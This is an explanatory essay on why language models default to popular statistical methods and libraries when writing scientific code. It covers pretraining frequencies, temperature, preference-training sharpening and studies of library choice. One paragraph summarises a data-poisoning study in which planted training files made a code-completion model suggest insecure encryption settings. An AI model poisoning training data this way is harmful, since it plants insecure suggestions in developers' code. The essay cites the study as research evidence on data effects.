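# Why language models reach for popular methods when they write scientific code

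## What popularity bias in generated code means

Popularity bias in generated code is a language model's tendency to use a common method or tool more often than its suitability for the task warrants. It arises when a request leaves a choice open. Suppose a researcher has employment figures for fifty states, some of which raised their minimum wage, and asks a model for code to estimate the effect on employment without naming a statistical method. Several methods would run on these data, and they can give different estimates when states raised their wages at different times, so the researcher's finding can depend on the method the model uses.

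Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) note in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* that programmers often don't name tools in their prompts and may not know which ones a task needs. Writing code for data analysis was the most common use of AI in research among the 1,260 quantitative researchers who answered the survey for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Anthropic recruited them by offering access to its own product, so they were probably more curious about AI than most researchers.

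### Models, libraries and estimators

Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers, that a large model's training data include much of the public web, along with code repositories, books and academic papers. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict each token from the ones before it. It learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this process, called sampling, the same request can produce different methods each time, so anyone who wants to know a model's habits has to repeat the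 request many times.

Post-training follows pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages for a model whose makers released all of its data. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training used worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and automatic rewards for answers that a program can check.

In statistics, an estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of an unknown quantity. A simple one for the minimum-wage question takes the average change in employment in the states that raised the wage and subtracts the average change in the states that did not. Few researchers code such rules from scratch; most load a library, also called a package, which is reusable code that carries out the method. When a model writes the line that loads a particular library, that line may also determine which method it uses.

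A coding agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and revises the code. *AI agents for economic research* (Korinek, 2025) teaches economists to build such agents and includes writing and debugging econometric code among the agents' tasks. One in five of Anthropic's respondents, and 39% of the economists, used a coding agent more than once a week. A researcher who uses an agent may not notice which estimator it chose until it appears in a finished table, or may never notice.

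### A term from recommender systems

The phrase "popularity bias" comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs and products. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) traces research on this bias back to a 2008 paper on little-known items. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019), for example, Abdollahpouri and Burke found that many algorithms suggested mostly popular films even to people who liked obscure ones.

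Some recommender systems suggest libraries to programmers based on the ones a project already uses. *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs* (Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2025) illustrates popularity bias in these systems with an example of a web application, though not with a measured result. The recommender suggests log4j, which records events, and junit, which runs tests, because so many projects use them. The less common commons-lang3 and micrometer-core would have suited the project better.

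Nguyen, Rubei and colleagues had already measured popularity bias in *Dealing with Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems for Third-party Libraries* (2023). They took 5,200 Java projects, showed a recommender named CrossRec half of each project's libraries, and hid the other half as the answer key. For each library, they counted how often it occurred in the training data, how many projects had it in their hidden half, and how many projects CrossRec suggested it to.

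| Library | Occurrences in training data | Projects that needed it | Projects that got it as a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| junit | 3,926 | 3,468 | 4,615 |
| log4j | 1,106 | 890 | 2,592 |
| mysql-connector-java | 627 | 97 | 1,065 |
| simple-jndi | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The row for junit is weak evidence of bias, since most projects did need it. The MySQL connector is stronger evidence, because CrossRec suggested it to about eleven times as many projects as had it in their hidden half. Suggestions had a rank correlation of 0.976 with training frequency (1 would be a perfect match), while Nguyen and colleagues put the correlation between suggestions and need at only 0.29. The 0.29 is uncertain, because recomputing it from the ten popular libraries that the paper lists gives about 0.64, though that is still well below 0.976. The answer key is also strict, because a library that a project never adopted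 might still have suited it.

Language models did not solve the problem. Di Sipio and colleagues tested small Llama models and, in most set-ups, explicitly told them to avoid popular libraries. The models never recovered more than a fifth of the libraries the projects needed. Those models were small even then and are now old, so we can infer little about current models from this result.

### Four quantities

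The three counts in the table correspond roughly to three of the quantities that anyone claiming popularity bias has to distinguish. Exposure is how often an option appears in the training data. Suitability is how well it meets the task's statistical or technical requirements, regardless of who else uses it. The pick rate is the share of requests in which the model uses the option even though nobody named it.

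The fourth quantity is use in current practice. CrossRec required no separate count of it, because its training data were the projects themselves. For a language model, exposure can differ from current practice, because old tutorials stay on the web after practitioners have moved on and developers reweight the data they collect. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, tuned their mix of programming languages to favour Python over Java and Markdown, and they repeated the best-rated web text up to seven times.

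Researchers can count exposure directly when the training data are public. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) measures how often each possible token follows a given string of text in the corpus. Most commercial developers keep the composition of their data private, so researchers have to guess at exposure for those companies' models from outside signs such as download counts.

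Suitability is the hardest of the four to measure, and the definition depends on it. The recommender literature never settled on a definition of popularity bias. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that some papers define it as any emphasis on popular items, some as a skew in the data, and some as recommending popular items more often than their popularity would justify. They proposed using the term only when the focus on popular items limits the system's value or harms someone. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) adopts that view and treats the focus as a problem when the predicted items are more popular than those the user normally picks. In statistical code, the task's requirements take the place of the user's taste. They are easier to argue about, since one can often check whether a method's assumptions hold.

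### Why a high pick rate proves nothing

Popular tools are often popular for good reasons. Twist and colleagues criticize models' defaults but grant that well-maintained, widely used libraries tend to give more reliable code that is easier to share. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that popular items are a sensible first offer when a system has little information about the user. A model is in much the same position when it gets a two-line request that doesn't describe the data.

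*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), the plan for a study of coding agents, rules out testing library choices against an even split because that would assume all the candidates are equally suitable, which is rarely true. The plan is to report the favourite's share and whether the favourite stays the same across tools and languages. Those figures measure how concentrated the choices are, which is not enough to show bias.

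Variety doesn't prove that the choices are good either. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 1,119 different libraries among 2,128 that coding agents added to projects. This suggests that agents don't rely on a small fixed set of favourites, but it doesn't show whether each library suited its project. Promoting variety can also make recommendations less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that LibSeek, a recommender designed to promote rare libraries, got about 3% of its suggestions right on the 5,200 projects, compared with 34% for CrossRec, which favours popular libraries more.

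### Inheriting a skew and amplifying it

Some invented numbers show how the quantities combine. Take a hundred requests that name no method. A long-established regression suits 70 of them and a newer estimator suits the other 30. The regression makes up 80% of the relevant training text, and the model uses it 95 times. In at least 25 cases, then, the regression was the wrong choice. The excess splits into two parts:

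pick rate − suitability = (exposure − suitability) + (pick rate − exposure)

25 = 10 + 15

Ten points came from the training data, and the model added fifteen. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners' work, similarly defines bias amplification as the gap between groups in a model's predictions minus the gap in its training data.

If the regression instead suited 95 of the hundred requests, the model would still amplify the skew by fifteen points, but it would no longer use the regression more often than the requests called for. A study can therefore establish amplification without establishing popularity bias, or the reverse. Totals can also hide mistakes. If the regression suited 70 requests and a model used it 70 times, but for some requests it didn't suit, the totals would show no excess. A sound test therefore has to judge suitability request by request.

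*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models amplify the biases in their training data, and that studies typically find larger effects in model output than in the data. It also points to a bias with no obvious source in the data, a preference for text written by language models. This argument concerns bias in general, and there is less evidence about programming tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) finds that models give more help with popular languages and frameworks, but says it is still an open question how much the AI adds to skews that already existed.

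### Three failures that look alike

When a model uses the old regression where it should use the newer estimator, the reason is not clear from the script. The three main possible reasons require different fixes.

The model may not know the alternative, meaning it cannot describe the method correctly when asked. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 but was trained on data that stopped in September 2024, so its training data included nothing about a method published in between. An older method can also be nearly absent from the data if few pages discuss it, and Barolo warns that models tend to give unreliable answers and confidently make things up in niche fields.

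A model may also know the alternative method but code it badly. Scott Cunningham, an economist who writes the newsletter causalinf, reported a similar failure in 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a package for a newer estimator by Callaway and Sant'Anna, and the package returned missing values where he knew there should be numbers. Over four hours the agent blamed the dataset, then the time counter, then empty cells, and a second session working alongside it did no better. The cause was an unsuitable version of the package, not the agent's script. Cunningham could tell that each diagnosis was wrong only because he had long been familiar with the method. The missing values were at least a visible sign of a problem, which is absent in a silent failure, where code runs without an error message and returns a wrong value.

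The last possibility is that the model can code the alternative but does not choose it. An experiment by Twist and colleagues comes close to showing this. They asked eight models to rank the best programming languages for five kinds of project, most of which required high speed or low-level control, and separately asked the same models to start writing each project. A model's top-ranked language was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rate may have changed. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this kind of mismatch a knowing-doing gap. In that paper's experiment, a model wrote out a standard rule for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, and 89% of its reasoning was correct, but its choices did not reliably follow the rule.

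A model may recommend a language that it can't write well, so the mismatch that Twist and colleagues found could hide some of the second failure. Three requests can separate the three failures: one for an explanation of the alternative, one for code that uses the alternative by name, and one for code with no method named. The second request, with its code checked against a known answer, matters most for judging the default. If the model gets the newer estimator wrong when asked for it, staying with the old regression may do less damage. If it codes the newer one correctly, the old default has no advantage on the tasks that the newer one suits.

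## How counts in the training data become a default choice

A method that is common in the training data becomes a model's default choice in several steps. Pretraining gives the more common method a higher probability, the first lines of a script determine most of what follows, and sampling and post-training can then widen the gap between common and less common methods. The arithmetic of each step is simple, but researchers have tested it mostly on names, sentences and school mathematics, and hardly at all on statistical methods.

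### Pretraining copies frequencies

Pretraining adjusts the model to lower a penalty. For each token, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose many passages in the training text lead up to a minimum-wage analysis in nearly the same words. In 70% of them the next line loads a package for the old regression, and in the other 30% it loads a package for the newer estimator. If the model gives the regression package probability q, its average penalty is

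−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q equals 0.7. With natural logarithms it is 0.61 there, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.93 at q = 0.95. A model that exaggerated the majority would score worse, so pretraining by itself pushes the model to copy a skew in the data rather than amplify it.

Real passages seldom repeat so neatly, so the model has to generalize from similar ones, which makes it harder to say which counts matter. English speakers say "donate the books to the library" but not "donate the library the books", although "give the library the books" is fine. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines which counts explain why models also give the odd phrasing a low probability. It compares 20 verbs that have one dominant rival phrasing with 20 equally frequent verbs that have none. In LLaMA-2 7B, the unusual phrasing was 2.36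 bits per word less predictable than the usual one for verbs with a rival, but only 0.91 bits less predictable for verbs without one. If methods work like verbs, a method's total number of mentions matters less than how often it appears where a rival could have been used. Regression is common throughout scientific text, but the relevant count for the minimum-wage request would be its share in policy evaluations.

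Models also learn preferences from indirect exposure. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on small models trained from scratch on about 88 million words. English speakers can say "I gave the dog a bone" or "I gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to use whichever form puts the shorter phrase first. The models learned to do the same. When the researchers balanced the two forms in the training text so that these sentences no longer showed the pattern, the models' preference weakened but survived, and reversing the sentences neutralized it. The preference still emerged when the researchers removed all such sentences. They then reordered sentences of every kind throughout the training text, and the preference faded as more of the text put long phrases first. This suggests that it came partly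 from the general habits of English. Similarly, a search for a package's name could miss some of what makes the package likely, such as the large amount of other text about regression.

### The first lines of a script

The probability of a whole script is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on all the tokens before it. In R, a programming language for statistics, the line `library(did)` loads Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, and `library(fixest)` loads a package for fast regressions. Say the model writes the regression line 70% of the time, and whichever package it loads, the matching method follows in 98% of cases. The regression then appears in

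0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 69.2%

of scripts. Nearly all of the choice happened at one line, because human programmers hardly ever load a package and then ignore it.

The import line doesn't always determine the method. The fixest package, for instance, also includes one of the newer estimators. A model that writes a plan before its code may have already named a method there. The model also carries forward information that isn't in the visible text. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examined how a model picks a number between 1 and 30. Changing one internal value just before the answer turned 17 into 15, although both begin with the same digit. Likewise, an import line may both reflect a choice already under way inside the model and steer the lines after it.

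### Temperature

When software samples a token, it divides the model's raw scores by a temperature setting, T. The raw scores are the logarithms of the probabilities plus a constant, so dividing them by T raises each probability to the power 1/T, and the software then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16 after rescaling.

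| Setting | Exponent | Common option | Rarer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| T = 0.7 | 1.43 | 77% | 23% |
| T = 0.5 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Always take the top option | no limit | 100% | 0% |

In experiments by Twist and colleagues, the variety of libraries a model used correlated with its default temperature, which was 0.6 to 0.7 for the open models and 1.0 for the closed ones. This correlation is consistent with the table, but it can't isolate the effect of temperature because open and closed models differ in many other ways.

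Temperature acts on the probabilities of tokens, and a method's probability can be split across several tokens. Suppose the regression has a 60% share, split evenly among three libraries whose names begin with different tokens, while the newer estimator has 40% through a single library. Software that always picks the most likely token will load the newer estimator's library every time, even though the regression is more common. At T = 0.5, the newer estimator is chosen 57% of the time. Low temperatures therefore favour methods whose users agree on one package, which is often but not always true of popular methods.

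### How preference training can sharpen a choice

Post-training can have the same effect as a low temperature. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings as a numerical reward. They then adjust the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Call the starting probabilities p0, the reward r and the strength of the penalty b. Training looks for the probabilities p that maximize the average of

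r(y) − b log(p(y) / p0(y))

over answers y that the model writes. To solve this, define a candidate p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = b log(p*(y)/p0(y)) + b log Z. Putting that into the objective leaves b log Z minus b times the average of log(p(y)/p*(y)). The average in the last term is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. So the ideal tuned model is

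p(y) ∝ p0(y) exp(r(y)/b)

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the reward contains a bias toward familiar text. They split r(y) into the answer's real quality, u(y), and a familiarity term, a log p0(y). If a is positive, raters give a more typical answer a higher score even when it is no better. Substituting this into the formula gives

p(y) ∝ p0(y)^(1 + a/b) exp(u(y)/b)

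When two methods have the same u, the last factor cancels and only the exponent 1 + a/b remains. When a equals b, the exponent is 2, and a 70/30 split becomes 84/16 even at a temperature of one. Sampling from the tuned model at T = 0.5 doubles the exponent again, to 4, and the split becomes 97/3, although nobody judged the regression to be the better method at any stage.

A real difference in quality can outweigh the bias, but only if the raters notice it. Without the familiarity term, a rarer method that starts at 70/30 reaches 50/50 if its quality is higher by 0.85b. With a equal to b, its quality must be higher by 1.69b, twice as much. Someone who doesn't know that the old regression can mislead when states raise wages at different dates will probably give both scripts the same score. An automatic test that only checks whether the code runs will also score them equally, and the bias then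 favors the familiar script.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the familiarity term in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt, as judged by those ratings, and computed how probable each answer was under a base model, which is a model that has only been pretrained. The more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of a was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

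This is good evidence that a is above zero, at least in that dataset. It isn't enough to calculate the exponent for any commercial model, because b varies between developers and a helpfulness rating is on a different scale from a trained reward. Answers rated equally correct can still differ in other ways. Typical answers may be clearer, for example, and raters would be right to reward that.

### Does post-training really narrow the choice?

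Zhang and colleagues measured how often the name of each US state occurs in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. When asked directly for a state, models kept returning a few names such as California and Texas. When asked for states together with their probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet produced a distribution close to the one in RedPajama (a divergence of 0.12, where 0 means identical). So the model could still closely reproduce the original frequencies, but its ordinary answers covered a much narrower range of states.

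Raising the temperature does not always undo this narrowing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts in which every option should have been equally likely, and found that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the top option's raw score was more than 14 units above the alternative's. A 14-unit gap gives odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2.

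Other results fit the formula less well. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compared the brand that a model names first in a category with the one it recommends. Across 102 models, the two differed in 26 of 42 categories. Models named Nike first for running shoes but recommended Brooks, and named Chrome first for web browsers but recommended Firefox. In three families of open models with a version released after each training stage, the recommendation shifted during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Those pairs contained almost no brand comparisons.

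If preference training rewarded only familiarity, the market leader should have gained. The formula can account for the shift through the quality term u, since raters may reward advice that sounds expert, but then it no longer predicts which option will win. Preference training can also concentrate choices on an option that was initially rare. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, pesto's share of the answers rose from 5% before post-training to 67% after preference optimization. In statistics, a similar shift might move a model away from the textbook regression and toward whichever method sounds most sophisticated. That could reduce popularity bias or create a different default that is just as rigid.

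Researchers also disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on worked examples preserved variety and preference optimization reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a comparison in which some model families lost the most variety during training on worked examples. The paper also finds that, depending on the model and dataset, output can be more varied than the human data it should match.

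Post-training data can also create a default choice. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stock story, about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A few thousand worked examples of data analysis that all load the same package could have a similar effect, and a count of the pretraining text would not include them.

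### Generated code compared with human code

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) use "generative monoculture" to mean that a model's output varies less than the human-written data for the same task. To test for it in code, they took 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and sampled 20 correct human solutions to each. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote solutions until each model had at least 20 correct ones for every problem. GPT-3.5 labelled the algorithms in every solution, and the researchers measured how much the labels overlapped between solutions to the same problem.

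For most problems, GPT-4's solutions used many of the same algorithms and covered a narrower range than the human solutions. A plagiarism detector found no similarity among the human solutions to any problem, but very high similarity among the models' solutions. GPT-4 was also right more than twice as often as the human contestants, and its programs used less time and memory. Claude 3 Sonnet's solutions also covered a narrower range than the human ones but ran less efficiently, so a narrow range doesn't by itself mean that a model has settled on the best approach.

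The comparison has some weaknesses. It compares one model with presumably many people, and twenty solutions by a single programmer would resemble each other too. The human solutions also stand in for training data that the developers keep private. Both models date from early 2024. Any correct algorithm for a contest problem gives the same answer, whereas two estimators can run without error on the same data and give different answers.

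Wu and colleagues conclude that human-feedback training reduces variety the most, but their evidence comes from book reviews. They gave each book an average sentiment score from 0 to 1 and counted the books that scored above 0.95. The share was 2.8% in human reviews and 5.9% in reviews by Llama 2 after pretraining alone. It rose to 44.7% for Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 trained further on example conversations, and 82.1% for the version tuned with human feedback. People like positive reviews, so the result may not carry over to a choice between two algorithms. The researchers did not run the same comparison on code because the open models they tried could not solve the problems.

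### How details in the request shift the odds

So far the request has been vague. A detail in it can offset even a large difference in exposure, because pretraining pushes the model to match frequencies in text that resembles the whole request. Suppose the common method appears nine times for every appearance of the rarer one, so that the starting odds are 9:1. The request then mentions a detail that is ten times likelier in text about the rarer method. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio:

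9:1 × 1:10 = 9:10

The rarer method now has a 53% share. A second, independent detail of the same strength would bring the odds to 9:100 and raise the method's share to 92%.

Sharpening acts on the odds after the model has taken the prompt's details into account, so it enlarges whichever lead exists at that point. With an exponent of 2 and no details, odds of 9:1 in favor of the popular method become 81:1, which leaves the rarer method with about 1%. If the prompt includes a detail that is five times as likely under the rarer method, the odds are 9:5, which would give that method 36%, but sharpening cuts this to 24%. If the detail is ten times as likely, 9:10 becomes 81:100 and the rarer method rises to 55%. A weak hint can therefore have little effect on a sharpened model's output, while a slightly stronger one changes the usual answer. Some users exploit this by describing in the prompt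 the features of their data that call for a particular method.

A model's answer depends on the wording of a request as well as the facts in it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports that base models, which have had no preference training, favored the recommended brand when a sentence was phrased as advice. Similarly, a model may answer "Which estimator should I use?" differently from "estimate the effect" because people write different things after the two phrases.

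A detail helps only if it is more common in training text about one method than in text about the other. Economists applied the old regression to policies with different start dates for many years, so a phrase like "the states raised their wages in different years" appears with both methods. The likelihood ratio for that phrase could be much nearer to one than to ten, even though an expert today would see it as a reason to avoid the old regression.

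### Why old methods keep their lead

Experts can change their practice within a few years, but the text they have already published remains. Suppose authors wrote 1,000 pages a year about the old regression for 20 years and then all switched to the newer estimator. Five years later, the newer estimator would account for only 5,000 of 25,000 pages, or 20%. At the same rate of publication, it would take another 15 years to reach half.

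The faster people publish, the sooner a newer method catches up with the old one in the training data. If every author switches at once, the newer method reaches half of the text about a task when the total amount written has doubled. This takes about seven years if the total grows by 10% a year. Real switches are slower because textbooks and course notes still teach the old method and some authors never change. Models also stop learning from new text at a cutoff date, and code written by models can add to the text about the old method. Developers could offset the lag by giving recent text more weight, but this would also give less weight to old material that is still correct.

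Old mistakes can persist in the same way. *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis* (2025), which concerns software engineering research, warns that a model may repeat statistical habits common in the papers it learned from, such as using a parametric test without checking its assumption that the data follow a certain distribution. The argument is plausible, but the paper presents it as a warning, not a measured result.

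A method that appeared after the training cutoff has no share of the training data. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, tasks that required new or altered library functions. Without help, the model solved between 0% and 1.5% of them, depending on the field. With usage examples in the prompt, it solved 59% to 73%. The model could write most of this code once it had examples, so it had mainly lacked text showing how to use the functions. Details about the data can't raise the odds of a method whose starting share is zero, but including the method's documentation in the prompt can.

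### Counting exposure in an open corpus

All of this assumes that exposure shapes what a model produces, which can be checked when the training data are open. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 named entities in the full training data of two OLMo models, 7.4 trillion tokens in all. The entities were 400 each of people, places, organizations, artworks and products. For each type, they chose the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities in a random sample of 5,000.

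The researchers then showed the models pairs of entities, asked which was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking. They compared this ranking, and one based on Wikipedia page views, with the ranking by exposure. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over the five types.

| Entities | Wikipedia page views | Judgments of the 7B model | Judgments of the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
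| All 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| Rare half | 0.101 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
| Popular half | 0.408 | 0.450 | 0.509 |

The larger model followed exposure more closely in every row. When Mozafari and colleagues instead asked for a popularity score between 0 and 1,000, the correlation over all entities was 0.614 for the smaller model and 0.753 for the larger one. The apparent strength of the link therefore depends on how the question is asked.

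The correlations in the top row are high partly because the sample contains only the two extremes, and it is easy to tell a world-famous city from an obscure village. Within either half, the correlations are much lower. For rare entities, the closest analogue of a little-used method, exposure explains only a small part of the ranking.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure in the training data more closely than popularity in the outside world. Their evidence is indirect, because they report correlations only with exposure, not with page views. Popularity outside the training data could explain both the mentions and the judgments.

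More importantly for scientific code, the study covers named entities and judgments about them, but not methods or choices. A model could correctly judge that the old regression is more popular than the newer estimator and still use the newer one. To learn about defaults, researchers would have to count how often each method appears in the corpus, then ask the model for code without specifying a method.

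### Changing the data and measuring again

Even a perfect correlation would leave the cause uncertain, because good tools attract both users and tutorials. A stronger test is to change the training data and see whether the output changes. Guo and colleagues did this by altering how often competing sentence forms appeared in the data for further training, and the model's preferences shifted in the predicted direction.

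The nearest example for code is a security paper, *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and Tromer, 2020), which showed that adding a few specially written files to a code-completion model's training data could make it suggest an insecure encryption setting, even though other settings would also run. But the researchers designed the files to have that effect, and the models were early and small. The result shows that training data can change which working option a model suggests, but not how much of today's defaults comes from ordinary differences in popularity.

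Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used a more general procedure. They went back to intermediate versions of two OLMo 2 models, edited the next batch of training text, and repeated that stretch of training. In one experiment, they chose facts the model had just learned and replaced every document in the batch that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. It fell to that level only when they replaced every document that mentioned either part, up to 44% of the batch. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. Direct mentions therefore caused some of the learning but not all of it, much as Yao and colleagues found for sentence forms.

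A second experiment swapped "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and the models' gender bias decreased. This is closer to a default choice because the model has to resolve an ambiguous case, but it doesn't involve code.

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) followed the effect of the training data through post-training. The researchers trained small models from scratch on mathematical text and worked solutions in several recognizable formats: short Python programs from the TinyGSM dataset, programs in the style of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset, and plain English. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers to school-level problems. The models soon wrote almost everything in a single format.

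Models sometimes settled on a format they had used less often before reinforcement learning. With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in the training mix, a model began reinforcement learning with 62% of its answers in that format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet it ended up using TinyGSM's almost exclusively. With eight copies, the starting split was similar, but the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate at the start, and its final accuracy was lower. The extra copies had pushed the model to a worse default, which would have been hard to predict from measurements taken before reinforcement learning. In most runs, though, the model settled on the most accurate format. Larger models trained on all three formats moved toward plain English, which had been the rarest in their answers.

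The formula for the ideal tuned model cannot explain all of this. If the reward is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, and b is small, the formula removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. Two formats that both produce right answers should therefore both survive. In practice one nearly vanished, so training narrowed the output more than the formula requires. Raising b tenfold preserved some answers in a second format at a similar accuracy, which is the direction the formula predicts.

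No published study appears to have counted statistical methods in an open corpus and compared the counts with a model's choices. None seems to have changed how often a method or library appears in ordinary training text and then measured the model's default again. Cost is one likely reason. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that developers often cannot afford to retrain a model fully for every data mix they might consider.

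The procedure of Nadkarni and colleagues would reduce the computing needed for such a test. Researchers could take an intermediate version of an open model, replace some of the tutorials on the old regression with equally good ones on the newer estimator, and resume training. They would then send the models trained on the edited and original data the same requests, without naming a method. They should measure the pick rate before and after post-training, given what Zhao and colleagues found. They would also need several runs of each version, because Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated the same stretch of training on identical data.

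## Which libraries, languages and services models choose

Researchers have counted which tools models choose far more often than which statistical methods they choose. They have found that models strongly favour certain libraries, programming languages and online services. It is harder to show that a favourite was a poor choice, or that models favoured it because it was popular.

Twist and colleagues studied in detail which libraries and languages eight models choose when they write code. The models, released between late 2022 and late 2024, were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, two Claude 3.5 models and four open models. Each was tested with its default settings and a new session for every request. Because the models date from that period, the rates may not match those of current models.

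### NumPy where the reference solution did without it

The library experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with reference solutions. The researchers removed tasks whose descriptions revealed a library used in the solution, which left 525. Each model answered every task three times, with an instruction to use at least one external library, meaning one that does not come with Python.

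All eight models used the same three libraries most: NumPy for arithmetic on arrays of numbers, pandas for tables, and Matplotlib for charts. NumPy stood out because the models often used it where the reference solution did not.

The paper gives two figures for how often models use NumPy when the reference solution doesn't, and they differ because they measure different things. The reference solution lacks NumPy in 305 tasks, and in 192 of those (63%), at least one of the 24 answers from the eight models imported it. The abstract's figure of "up to 45%" is for a single model, and it is a share of the tasks in which that model used NumPy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used NumPy in 340 tasks, and 152 of these (45%) had a reference solution without it. The table gives both shares for five of the models, calculated from the paper's counts.

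| Model | Tasks where it used NumPy | Reference lacks NumPy | Share of its NumPy tasks | Share of the 305 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 371 | 165 | 44% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 340 | 152 | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 314 | 133 | 42% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 238 | 83 | 35% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 206 | 76 | 37% | 25% |

The last column comes closest to a rate of overuse, because it covers only tasks that someone had solved without NumPy. Even so, it does not count mistakes, since a reference solution is only one of many that work. One task, for example, asks for lists of random integers and the mean of each list. Python's built-in tools and NumPy can both do this correctly in a few lines, although NumPy makes the program depend on an extra package. The prompt also required an external library, so a model had to import one even for a task this simple. That requirement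 does not fully explain the models' choices, because they favoured much the same libraries under softer versions of the prompt.

The method of counting also inflates the models' figures, because a task counts if any of a model's three answers used NumPy, whereas each task had only one reference solution. This makes the models' lower use of SciPy, a library of statistical tests, optimization routines and other scientific methods, more telling. The reference solutions used SciPy in 62 tasks, and seven of the eight models used it in fewer, from 29 for DeepSeek-LLM to 59 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Seven of the eight also used NumPy in more tasks than the 220 where the reference solutions did. Popularity bias would produce this pattern of using a general library more and a specialized one less. But the counts don't show whether the answers without SciPy were any worse.

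Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries over the 525 tasks. Twist and colleagues consider this a lack of diversity, because more than 7,000 Python libraries had passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But the reference solutions used a similar number, 34 in total.

### Established libraries and newer rivals

The study also compared four favourites with rivals that were gaining users' attention faster. Two comparisons come from the BigCodeBench tasks, and the other two from requests to "write the initial code" for a project, which the researchers sent to each model 100 times.

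| Kind of work | Favourite | How often | Rival | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | pandas (2010) | 58% of tasks | Polars (2020) | never |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% of tasks | Plotly (2013) | one task |
| Web server | Flask (2010) | 88% of responses | FastAPI (2018) | 9% of responses |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% of responses | Ray (2016) | 16% of responses |

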